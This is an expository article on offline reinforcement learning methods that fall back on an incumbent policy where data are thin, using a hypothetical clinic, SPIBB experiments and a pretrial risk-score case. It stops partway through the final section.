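# Falling back to existing behavior where evidence is thin: when it protects and what it locks in

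## What it means to defer to an incumbent policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions. A program learns, from its own actions or from records of others' actions, to make choices that increase a numerical score called the reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A hospital's prescribing habits, the software that steers a robot arm and a language model all fit this definition. For language models, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

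Training usually involves an incumbent policy, either one already in use or the one from which training begins. Many training methods defer to the incumbent, meaning that they keep the new policy at or near it wherever the evidence for something better is weak. The case for deference is that the incumbent has a track record, while a bad guess about an untried action can injure a patient or wreck a machine. But incumbents have faults too, and deference also preserves any fault that nobody has gathered evidence about. How much a method protects and how much it locks in depend on its details, especially what counts as thin evidence.

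### A clinic with two treatments

An invented clinic illustrates most of this. It has treated 300 patients for the same illness. Of these, 297 received treatment A, and 60% of them recovered. The other three received treatment B, and all of them recovered. A recovery earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0, so a treatment's average reward is its recovery rate. For simplicity, all patients are alike, so there is one situation and two actions.

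The clinic's policy is to choose A with probability 99% and B with probability 1%. Because this policy produced the records, it is also the behavior policy. Hospitals don't write their habits down as probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines the behavior policy by the patterns in how clinicians select treatments, and uses the records to estimate how likely each treatment is for a patient in a given state.

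Data coverage is how often the records contain a given action in a given situation. Here A has good coverage and B has almost none. Such gaps are normal in medicine. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that health records hold limited samples of the possible combinations of patient state and treatment, and that trying the missing ones is not always feasible or safe. Learning from a fixed set of records, without being able to try anything new, is called offline reinforcement learning.

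### Taking the best average

The obvious rule is to use the treatment with the highest average reward. B has 100% and A has 60%, so the rule assigns B to every future patient based on three recoveries.

If B actually cured only half of its patients, three recoveries in a row would still happen one time in eight. A clinic usually has more than one rare treatment. If it has ten, each tried on three patients and each curing half, there is a 74% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and the rule will then pick it. Averages over small samples vary widely, so picking the highest one favors treatments that did well by chance. This is the optimizer's curse. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) traces it to an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Underestimating a mediocre action does no harm, because nobody was going to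 use it, but a single large overestimate of any option can decide the choice.

In their extreme example, one action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 recorded trials, while 999 other actions each succeed 1% of the time and have one recorded trial. At least one of those 999 trials almost certainly succeeded, so a terrible action almost always has the best average, at 100%.

Adding more records of the good action does not fix this. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove it with two actions whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, each observed with random noise. The records hold one trial of the bad action and any number of the good one. The estimate for the good action falls below 1 half the time, and the trial of the bad action comes out at 1 or more at least 15% of the time. The two events are independent, so the rule picks the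 bad action at least 7.5% of the time, however many trials of the good action there are.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard learning algorithm to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records therefore showed poor outcomes for aggressive treatment, and the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher despite having almost no data on it.

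### Pessimism

The statistical remedy is to stop comparing averages and compare the low ends of what the data allow. This is pessimism. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, supplies the low end for rewards between 0 and 1. After n trials, with 95% confidence, the true average is at least

observed average − √(ln 20 / 2n)

For A, with 297 trials, the subtraction is 0.07 and the lower bound is 0.53. For B, with three trials, the subtraction is 0.71 and the lower bound is 0.29. The pessimistic rule takes the higher bound, so it always gives A. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) subtracts slightly more so that the bounds hold for all actions at once. That puts A at 0.51 and B at 0.15, so the rule still gives A. Medical researchers have also used the idea. In a sepsis study described by Riachi and colleagues, they learned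 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound on its estimated value.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that when a pessimistic learner chooses by lower bounds, its loss depends only on how much it underestimates the best policy, not on its errors about the others. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the records cover the best action. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this coverage with a number, C, which in a case as simple as the clinic is 1 divided by the best action's share of the records. The gap between the best action and the chosen one shrinks in proportion to √(C/N), where N is the number of records. If A is the better treatment, C is 1.01, and with 300 patients their formula limits the loss to about 24 percentage points, with 90% confidence. If B is better, C is 100 and the formula gives no limit. The clinic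 would then need 99 times as many patients to get the same assurance.

The pessimistic rule that led to "never B" also makes that decision hard to correct. If seven patients had received B and all recovered, B's lower bound would have risen to 0.54, above A's. But a clinic that follows the rule stops giving B after the third patient, so it never collects that evidence. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, 2025) studies learners that start with old records and can then gather new ones. Pessimism is suitable when the policy will be used only briefly. Over a long run, favoring uncertain actions is better because trying them shows which are good. The proposed algorithm moves gradually from the pessimistic approach to the optimistic one.

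Pessimism favors A because of the 297 records, and it would do the same if those records had come from another hospital, so strictly speaking it is not deference. But the clinic's habits determined what went into the records, so in practice preferring well-covered actions tends to favor what the clinic already does. A larger penalty strengthens this tendency. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that as the penalty grows without limit, the rule reduces to imitation, picking the most frequent action in the records.

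### Copying the clinic where records are few

A more literal way to defer is to set a threshold, say 20 patients. Any treatment with fewer records keeps exactly the probability the clinic gave it, and the rest of the probability goes to whichever treatment looks best among those with enough records. This is the idea of baseline bootstrapping, a method from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019).

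B has three records, so the new policy keeps it at 1%. The remaining 99% goes to A, the only treatment above the threshold, so the new policy is the same as the clinic's old one.

Copying the clinic's 1% rate is more useful than never giving B, because about 17 of the next 1,700 patients will receive it. That brings B to 20 records, and B can then be evaluated on its results in a second round of training. This is possible only because the clinic was already giving B occasionally. If its doctors had never used B, copying them would keep its rate at zero permanently.

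### Penalizing distance from the clinic

The remaining rule sets no threshold. It lets the new policy go anywhere, but charges for the distance traveled. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for two policies π and π_ref is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

with the sum running over all actions y. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. The policy π_ref from which training measures the drift is the reference policy; here it is the clinic's. Always giving B lies ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, away from the clinic, because B's probability rises a hundredfold. Always giving A lies only 0.01 nats away. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies generally gives a different number. In the order shown here, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains,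 the charge is large when the new policy puts substantial probability on something the reference makes unlikely.

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where r(y) is the estimated reward of action y, and β sets the price of drift. Lambert describes this penalty as part of most training of language models on human feedback as of 2026. The best policy has an exact formula, and a few lines are enough to derive it. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

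Σ π(y) · [ ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives

Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a policy, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and let q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The quantity to minimize is then KL(π, q) − ln Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two policies coincide. So the optimum is q itself:

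π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In the clinic the estimated rewards are 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B. With β = 0.1, the 0.4 difference multiplies the odds of B by exp(4), or about 55. The odds of B rise from 1 to 99 to about 55 to 99, which raises its share from 1% to 36%. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, so at β = 1, B gets only 1.5%. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises B's share to 97%. An action with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability.

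### Evidence and habit

The formula uses the estimated rewards, the clinic's probabilities and β, but not the number of patients. Suppose the clinic had treated 30,000 people in the same proportions, and all 300 patients on B had recovered. Any doctor would switch to B. The pessimistic rule would also choose B, since its lower bounds would be 0.93 for B and 0.59 for A. The copying rule would switch too, since B would be far above its threshold, but the KL penalty would still give B a probability of 36%.

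The table compares the rules. Its last two columns are based on the original 300 patients and show the share of future patients who would recover if B's true cure rate were 50% or 90%, with A's at 60% in both cases.

| Rule | B's share, 3 records of B | B's share, 300 records of B | Recoveries if B cures 50% | Recoveries if B cures 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
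| Pessimism | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Copy the clinic below 20 records | 1% | 100% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 36% | 36% | 56.4% | 70.7% |

A bet of 36% on three patients is defensible because it gives up less than four points if B is poor and gains more than ten if B is excellent. But the size of the bet does not depend on the strength of the evidence.

The error can also run in the other direction. Suppose a clinic assigns treatments A and B by coin toss and has kept only ten records, in which three of five patients recovered on A and all five recovered on B. The copying rule leaves the split at 50–50. The KL penalty multiplies the even starting odds by 55 and gives B to 98% of patients, even though the clinic has only five records for each treatment.

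The penalty is partly justified when the reference policy itself produced the records, because an action it rarely takes will also have few records. A low reference probability is then a sign of thin evidence, but only a rough one, since 1% can mean three patients in one data set and 300 in another. Huang and colleagues add that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty even when a low probability does indicate thin evidence. They measure poor coverage by the average ratio of new to reference probability, which is 100 for a policy that always gives B. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, which gives 4.6.

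Buckman and colleagues compared two kinds of penalty, one based on the amount of evidence and one on closeness to the recorded behavior. They measured closeness with a distance other than KL, but their analysis also covers KL penalties. On a small grid world, with data sets of up to 200,000 recorded moves, the evidence-based method approached the best possible policy as data accumulated. The closeness-based method did not, because its penalty persists even when the records describe the environment perfectly. They argued that a principled schedule for shrinking the closeness penalty as data grow would require an estimate of uncertainty, and that if such an estimate is available, an evidence-based penalty is the better choice. They thought closeness penalties were popular because the distance between two policies is easy to compute, while in 2020 nobody had a sound way to compute the necessary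 uncertainty for neural networks.

### No worse than the incumbent

Methods that defer often come with a guarantee of safe policy improvement. In a typical version, from Laroche and colleagues, the new policy has a high probability of performing at least as well as the baseline policy, up to a small margin. The baseline is whatever policy the new one must not fall below. In the clinic, one policy serves as behavior policy, reference and baseline, though elsewhere these can be three different policies.

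The KL penalty does not guarantee even this much. If B really cures 50%, the penalized policy lowers the recovery rate from the clinic's 59.9% to 56.4%. The penalty ensures only that the optimum is no worse than the reference policy by the estimated rewards, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and incurs no penalty.

When the promise holds, it holds only relative to the clinic's existing policy. Suppose that 80% of these patients would recover without treatment, and that A does harm. The clinic treats everyone, so its records contain no untreated patients, and none of the four rules can detect the harm. A new policy under which 60% recover keeps the promise, even though one patient in five stays ill because of the treatment. An absolute standard would have to set a figure that does not depend on the clinic, such as 75% recovery. Pessimism at least gives a number to compare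 with that standard, the 53% lower bound for A. But the clinic would need outside evidence, such as a trial with an untreated group, to learn whether 53% is good or bad for this illness.

How good the incumbent is therefore matters more than how faithfully a method follows it. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze the crudest form of deference, always taking the most frequent action in the records. If the best action makes up more than half of the records, the expected loss shrinks exponentially as records accumulate, faster than it can under pessimism. If the best action makes up less than half, the rule can fail completely, and more records of the same kind do not help. The clinic gives A 99% of the time, so copying the majority is close to the ideal rule if A is the better treatment. If B is better, the rule will still choose A even after the clinic treats another million patients in the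 same way.

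## Offline reinforcement learning: copying the baseline where an action was rarely tried

The clinic had one kind of patient and one decision. Most control problems involve a series of decisions, in which each action earns a reward and changes the situation for the next decision. Researchers call the situation a state and count records by state-action pair. A robot with 25 positions and four moves has 100 such pairs. Its records may contain some pairs thousands of times and others once.

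Thin evidence does more damage when decisions come in sequence. An action's value then includes later rewards, so a learner computes it from the estimated values of the states that come next. If the learner overestimates one rarely tried action, it also overestimates every action that leads there, and the learned policy may take many steps to reach a reward that does not exist. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to keep the new policy close to actions that the data support. Some methods constrain the policy itself, and others lower the estimated value of unsupported actions.

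Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche and colleagues, constrains the policy, extending the clinic's copying rule to chains of decisions.

### Two earlier approaches

SPIBB followed two other attempts to find a new policy that, with high probability, does no worse than the old one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published the first, high-confidence policy improvement, in 2015. As Laroche and colleagues describe it, the method splits the records in two. It trains a policy on one part and mixes it with the baseline in various proportions. It then uses the other part to estimate each mixture's performance, and returns the mixture whose estimate has the highest lower bound. The estimates come from importance sampling, which reweights each recorded sequence of actions by how much more or less likely the mixture is to produce it than the baseline. Each weight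 is a product of one probability ratio per step, so the weights vary widely in long tasks, and the data required grows exponentially with task length.

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) used a model of the environment based on records of how often each action in each state led to each next state. Each of these frequencies has a statistical margin of error, and they treated any environment within the margins as plausible. They looked for the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline in the least favorable plausible environment. They proved that finding this policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently at scale, and they offered approximations.

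The experiments below also test two simpler methods from the same line of work for comparison. A robust method maximizes performance in the worst plausible environment, without using the baseline. A reward-adjusted method subtracts κ/√n from the reward of any state-action pair with n records, where κ is a tuning constant, and then plans as usual.

Petrik and colleagues also showed that this caution is unnecessary if the records contain every state-action pair often enough, because a learner can then pick the best policy in the estimated model. But a single rarely tried pair breaks this condition. Laroche and colleagues allowed some pairs to fall short of it and copied the baseline for those pairs.

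### How the copying works

SPIBB takes the records, the baseline's probabilities and a threshold. It marks every state-action pair with fewer records than the threshold as uncertain. It then builds the estimated model, in which each action leads to each next state as often as it did in the records and earns the average recorded reward.

The algorithm starts with the baseline as its policy. It first computes the value of every action in the model, assuming that the current policy makes all later choices. Then, in each state, it gives every uncertain action exactly the baseline's probability and puts the remaining probability on the well-recorded action with the highest value. This changes the later choices, and therefore the values, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues proved that the final policy has the highest value in the model of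 all policies that copy the baseline on uncertain actions.

They also tested a relaxed version, which can make an uncertain action less likely than it is under the baseline but never more likely.

Suppose a state has four actions, the threshold is 10, and most of the records come from an older policy that seldom took actions 3 and 4.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Strict copying | Relaxed copying |
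|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40 | 0.6 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Under strict copying, actions 3 and 4 keep their baseline probabilities of 20% and 10%, and the other 70% goes to action 2, the better of the two well-recorded actions. The relaxed version assigns probability in order of estimated value, starting with the highest. Action 3 gets its ceiling of 20%, and action 2, which has no ceiling, gets the remaining 80%.

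If the estimates are right, the baseline earns 0.58 on average, strict copying 0.62 and relaxed copying 0.66. Always taking action 3 would earn 0.9, so strict copying falls 0.28 short and relaxed copying 0.24.

But the 0.9 comes from only four records. If those records overstate the value of action 3 and it is really worth 0.3, a policy that always takes it earns 0.3, while the baseline earns 0.46. Strict copying earns 0.50 and relaxed copying 0.54. Both still beat the baseline, because all three policies take action 3 20% of the time, so its true value doesn't affect the comparison. Copying the baseline's probability for an uncertain action prevents that action from making the new policy better or worse than the old one. If action 3 is harmful, the new policy still takes it in one decision out of five.

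The relaxed version takes more risk with action 4, dropping it after one poor result. If that result was bad luck, the policy loses a good action, which is why the relaxed version has no proof of safety.

### The guarantee and the records it requires

For strict copying, Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's by no more than

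ζ = (4·V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − G

Here N is the threshold, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible total reward. The discount γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. It is never negative, because the method can choose the baseline itself.

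The proof bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment, once for the new policy and once for the baseline, and the two errors add up to the first term. Uncertain pairs would normally spoil both estimates. To avoid this, the proof treats a well-recorded action and the copied behavior that follows it as a single choice, such as "take action 2, then do whatever the baseline does until the next free choice." Because the baseline produced the records, they show how such stretches turn out on average, even if the effect of each rare action by itself is unknown.

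This explains the theorem's main assumptions. The baseline's probabilities must be known, and the baseline must have produced the records, which rules out the four-action state above. There must also be finitely many states and actions, and the next state must depend only on the current state and action.

The numbers are discouraging. The main test environment of Laroche and colleagues has 25 states, four actions and a maximum reward of 1. With a discount of 0.95, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the condition for trusting the whole model is

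8 / (0.1² × 0.05²) × ln( 2 × 25 × 4 × 2²⁵ / 0.05 ) ≈ 320,000 × 25.6 ≈ 8.2 million

visits to every state-action pair. The theorem for copying has a constant four times as large, so without help from G it requires about 33 million visits to each pair that the new policy may change. The experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. At a threshold of 20, the first term of ζ is 128, in a task where no policy can earn more than 1. The theorem is correct, but at practical thresholds it rules nothing out, and the case for copying has to come from experiments.

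### Grid, random environments and helicopter

The test environment is a five-by-five grid. A program starts in one corner and earns 1 for reaching the opposite one. Each move has a 75% chance of going in the intended direction, 10% of going to each side and 5% of going backward. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times. Each time, they recorded between 10 and 10,000 journeys under the baseline, trained every method on them and scored the results in the true grid. They reported the mean score and also the mean of the worst 1% of runs, which shows how badly a method fails when its data are misleading.

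Plain learning, which relies on the estimated model everywhere, beat the baseline on average but stayed far from the optimum, and its worst runs were catastrophic. More data did not reliably help, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even large data sets contain them only once or twice. A lucky result from one of these actions can then change the whole policy. Strict copying avoided this problem, apart from slight losses with low thresholds on the smallest data sets. Relaxed copying performed better than strict copying, and even its worst 1% of runs stayed above the baseline.

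The robust method did worse than plain learning. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data are densest and the error margins smallest, instead of heading for the goal. The reward-adjusted method behaved the same way when κ was 0.004 or more. At 0.002 or less it behaved like plain learning. At 0.003 it matched the best mean scores, though some of its runs on small data sets were still disastrous. The theory behind the method implies a κ of about 100. High-confidence improvement was nearly safe, but only after tuning that reduced its nominal confidence to 10%.

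In a second set of experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated random environments and built baselines at nine levels between random behavior and the optimum. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal, plain learning and the reward-adjusted method had the best averages and were also the safest. Copying was too cautious on small data sets and caught up only on larger ones. With a baseline nine tenths of the way to optimal, only the copying methods stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. Copying therefore helps most when the baseline is already good, because a bad baseline is easy to beat and copying it mostly delays the improvement.

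In another experiment on the grid, the records came from random moves instead of the baseline, but both versions still copied the baseline. This breaks an assumption of the theorem. Both versions still beat their competitors, although they were not fully safe with thresholds up to 10 and at most 20 recorded journeys. The strict version now did slightly better than the relaxed one. When a competent baseline produces the records, a rare action tends to be a poor one, because the baseline avoids bad actions. The relaxed version benefits from dropping rare actions in that case, but it loses this advantage with random records, where rarity doesn't indicate that an action is poor.

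The last test was a simulated helicopter, with nine combinations of thrust and a reward for landing near a target. Position and speed vary continuously, so exact states almost never recur and can't usefully be counted. The researchers instead counted similar states, with each record of the same action adding at most 1 to the count, and less the further away its state was. Over 300 runs, a standard neural-network learner did worse than the baseline on average, and the mean of its worst 10% of runs was as low as the task allows. When the learner copied the baseline wherever the count fell below a threshold, the average improved at any threshold of 1 or more, and the worst 10% improved at 8 or more. The result depends on a measure of similarity that suits this task, and other tasks may not have an equally obvious one.

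### A softer rule and a failed proof

With a threshold of 10, nine records forbid any increase in an action's probability, and ten permit any change at all. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. In each state, every shift of probability costs its size times the uncertainty of the action, and the total may not exceed a fixed amount ε:

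Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here π is the new policy, π_b is the baseline, and the error e(s,a) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of records n grows.

In the four-action state, if the error is exactly 1/√n and the budget is 0.1, the best use of the budget is to move 16 percentage points from action 1 to action 3. Action 3 then has a share of 36%, where SPIBB would have kept it at 20%. If action 3's true value is 0.9, the average rises from the baseline's 0.58 to 0.64. If its true value is 0.3, the average falls from the baseline's 0.46 to 0.43. The soft rule allows a small possible loss that strict copying would have prevented, and the budget limits the size of that loss.

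In experiments on a grid and a navigation task, the soft version beat SPIBB in both average score and safety. Nadjahi and colleagues also proved a safety guarantee, but the proof needs the extra assumption that uncertainty at the next step is, on average, at most slightly less than 1/γ times the uncertainty at the current step.

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed that this assumption fails even in very simple environments. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to either of two final states with equal probability. After 100 visits to the first state, each final state has been visited about 50 times. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it is about 1.41 times as large at the second step as at the first. With a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows it to be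 only about 1.05 times as large. In randomly generated environments, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption everywhere at any discount factor above 0.6.

They repaired the proof by requiring the new policy, in every state, to choose actions that did at least as well on average as the baseline's, judged by the total rewards that followed them in the records. The repaired version performed almost as well as the original. Another variant, which penalizes only increases in an action's probability, performed best of the whole family but has no guarantee. Across two benchmarks, methods that penalize uncertain values tended to have better average performance, while methods that restrict the policy had better worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

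Scholl and colleagues then asked how much data the guarantees need to be useful. They simulated a boat on a river with 25 positions, where the reward rises as the boat nears a waterfall and going over sends it back to the start. To guarantee a score no more than 8 points below the baseline's, they calculated that SPIBB would need a threshold of about 1.8 million visits per state-action pair (the theorem's formula gives about 2.1 million at their stated 5% failure rate). With fewer visits SPIBB would just return the baseline, so they left it out of the test. They ran the repaired soft version with a baseline that scores 29.5. The guaranteed minimum was therefore 21.5, barely above the 20.7 that random paddling scores. With 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, about the same as the baseline. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper error formula,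 while the optimum is 43.1. Every run scored above the guaranteed minimum, so the guarantee was probably far too loose.

### Adding knowledge to the records

A tighter proof can reduce the data requirement. The term 2^S in the theorem allows for actions that might lead to any state, and it makes the required count grow in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) rewrites each many-way outcome as a chain of two-way outcomes, separating the first state from the others, then the second from the rest, and so on. This changes only the proof and leaves the algorithm the same, but the required count now grows with the logarithm of the number of states. For the five-by-five grid, the paper's first formula reduces the requirement from 33 million visits to about 18 million. A second formula reduces it further, and with it SPIBB began to beat the grid's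 baseline with about half as much data. Even so, an environment with 100 states requires more than 10 million records per pair, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

SPIBB requires a known baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) studies how to estimate one from the data when nobody has written it down. The estimates are weakest for rarely tried actions, where SPIBB copies the baseline. In the four-action state, the recorded frequencies would put action 3 at 4% instead of 20%, so SPIBB would copy the older policy rather than the baseline now in use.

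Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records of actions known to have the same odds. On an icy floor, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere, so a slip on one tile is evidence about all of them. Pooling lifts many more state-action pairs above the threshold. In a grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the method reached the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data.

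Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one wrong estimate distorts many pairs. In three of the five environments, the worst of 1,024 runs fell further below the baseline than it did under ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold reduced the problem. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the theorem's margin, but this is weak reassurance because the margin was about 41 points for the rock-paper-scissors game and 2,895 for a simulated taxi.

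All these methods measure safety against the baseline, so they can miss cases where the baseline itself is unsafe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds an absolute standard. Its method is given the forbidden states, the target states and the possible transitions. It uses the records to compute a range for each transition's probability. For each action, it then computes the worst-case chance of reaching a target without first entering a forbidden state, and removes the action if that chance is too low. SPIBB chooses among the remaining actions.

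On four benchmarks, the filter prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly with little data. Unlike plain copying, it can correct dangerous baseline behavior, because the lists of states come from people rather than from the baseline. But an action with few records has wide probability ranges and may fail the test for that reason alone. The filter also covers only the dangers that people have listed.

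### When the records outweigh the reward

All these experiments used correct rewards and thin data, but Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested incorrect rewards in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They took standard records of a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward quickly without falling, and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values. They then trained a pessimistic offline learner on each version.

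The resulting policies often hopped much better than the policy that produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the false rewards favored staying upright. Li and colleagues found the effect with five different algorithms on dozens of data sets.

They attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner treats anything outside the records as bad, so it favors policies that can stay within them for a long time. Recordings of the robot stop when it falls, so only an upright robot stays within the data. In a small grid with a key and lava, the records likewise ended at the lava but continued after a program reached the key. A pessimistic learner found the key under all three false rewards, while simple imitation of the records failed. Imitation considers one action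 at a time, so it can drift into a state where the records end, whereas the pessimistic learner accounts for later steps.

Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner does well if either the reward is right or the data are biased in a helpful direction. This protects against badly specified rewards, but it also means that a good result does not show that the learner used the reward at all. Li and colleagues therefore recommend routinely training on false rewards to check how much of the result is determined by the data alone.

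Li and colleagues warn that when the data has an unhelpful bias, even the correct reward may not produce the right behavior. The robust method in the five-by-five grid looks like an example, since it had the true reward but stayed in the middle, where the records were densest. If operators notice that such a system is pursuing the wrong thing, correcting the reward may change very little, and they may have to change the data. Li and colleagues also found that broader data can make a learner more sensitive to an imperfect reward, so wide coverage brings better options but less accidental protection against errors in the reward.

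### Whether repeated rounds fill the gaps

As in the clinic, strict copying can gather the missing evidence over several rounds if the baseline already tries the action sometimes. In the four-action state, action 3 needs six more records to reach the threshold. It is chosen on 20% of visits, so this takes about 30 visits. Action 4 needs nine more records, which takes about 90 visits.

Relaxed copying is much less suitable. It gives action 4 a probability of zero after one poor result, so no later round will try it again. Action 3 keeps its 20% only while its estimated value stays above that of action 2, so a few unlucky results could eliminate it too. Laroche and colleagues mention this exception. The relaxed version performed best in most of their tests, but it may be better to keep trying the uncertain actions when training happens in several rounds.

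Even under strict copying, the evidence may come very slowly. If the baseline reaches a state once in 1,000 journeys and takes a certain action there 1% of the time, one record takes about 100,000 journeys and ten records take a million. An improved policy may also stop visiting the state, because its better choices earlier on lead elsewhere. No new records of the action would then arrive, even though the policy would still take it 1% of the time in that state. Laroche and colleagues had in mind uses such as crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a single treatment can take years to appear. A bad update would do lasting harm there, which is a good reason for caution, but collecting a second round of data would also take years.

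The guarantee weakens with repetition as well. If each round's policy becomes the next baseline, the permitted losses add up. With a margin of 0.1 per round, a policy that starts at 0.4 has no guaranteed score left after four rounds, and a 5% chance of failure per round can add up to almost 20%. The theorem also requires records from the current baseline, so it doesn't cover a pool of old and new records. Discarding the old records avoids this problem but resets the count of how often each action was tried.

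Repeatedly updating the baseline without collecting new data removes the protection that a single cautious update provides. Nadjahi and colleagues discuss methods that keep each update close to the previous policy. If the dataset is fixed and the baseline moves with every update, these methods end up at the policy that looks best in the estimated model, the same policy that unconstrained learning would reach directly.

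## Pretrial risk scores: improving a fixed rule that never varied

Copying the baseline can produce the missing evidence over time if the baseline occasionally selects the alternative. Many public policy rules never do, because they are fixed formulas that treat everyone with the same record the same way, partly so that anyone can check them. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied one such rule in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, and asked whether data collected under the rule could justify changing it.

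### What the score recommends

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge decides whether the person can go home on a signature bond, which requires no money, or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an advisory tool for this decision. It uses eight risk factors, including age, current and pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

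Anyone with at least 4 points gets the flag. A current violent charge counts for 2 points, or 3 if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge adds 1, any earlier conviction adds 1, and earlier violent convictions add 1 or 2 more. A 30-year-old facing a violent charge, with another charge pending and one nonviolent conviction, has 4 points and gets the flag.

The PSA automatically recommends cash bail and the strictest supervision when a defendant has a flag or faces certain serious charges. In all other cases, it recommends a signature bond if both scores are below 5, and cash bail otherwise. The judge is free to disagree.

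### No record of the alternative

From 2017 to 2019, researchers ran a trial that randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, and the judge saw the PSA in 948 of these. But the trial never varied what the PSA recommended. The records show what happened to people with 4 points when the judge saw a flag and when the judge saw no PSA, but they include nobody with 4 points whose PSA came without a flag.

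Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Importance sampling fails here because it divides by the probability of each recommendation, and the alternative had a probability of zero. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out that if a policy never takes an action in some state, its records cannot identify the reward for that action, however many there are. A count threshold would therefore keep the flag forever.

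An analyst could instead fit a curve to the people without flags and extend it to those with 4 or more points. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* tests this approach in a simulation, where it does much worse than the existing rule. The curve fits the recorded cases, but the data do not constrain it beyond them.

### Comparing rules at their worst

Ben-Michael and colleagues replaced the single curve with a range. Their method has four steps:

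1. Estimate the outcomes under the existing rule, with a margin for sampling error.
2. Assume a limit on how quickly outcomes can change from one point total to the next, and use it to bound the outcomes that nobody has observed.
3. Score each candidate rule as if every unobserved outcome were at the bad end of its range.
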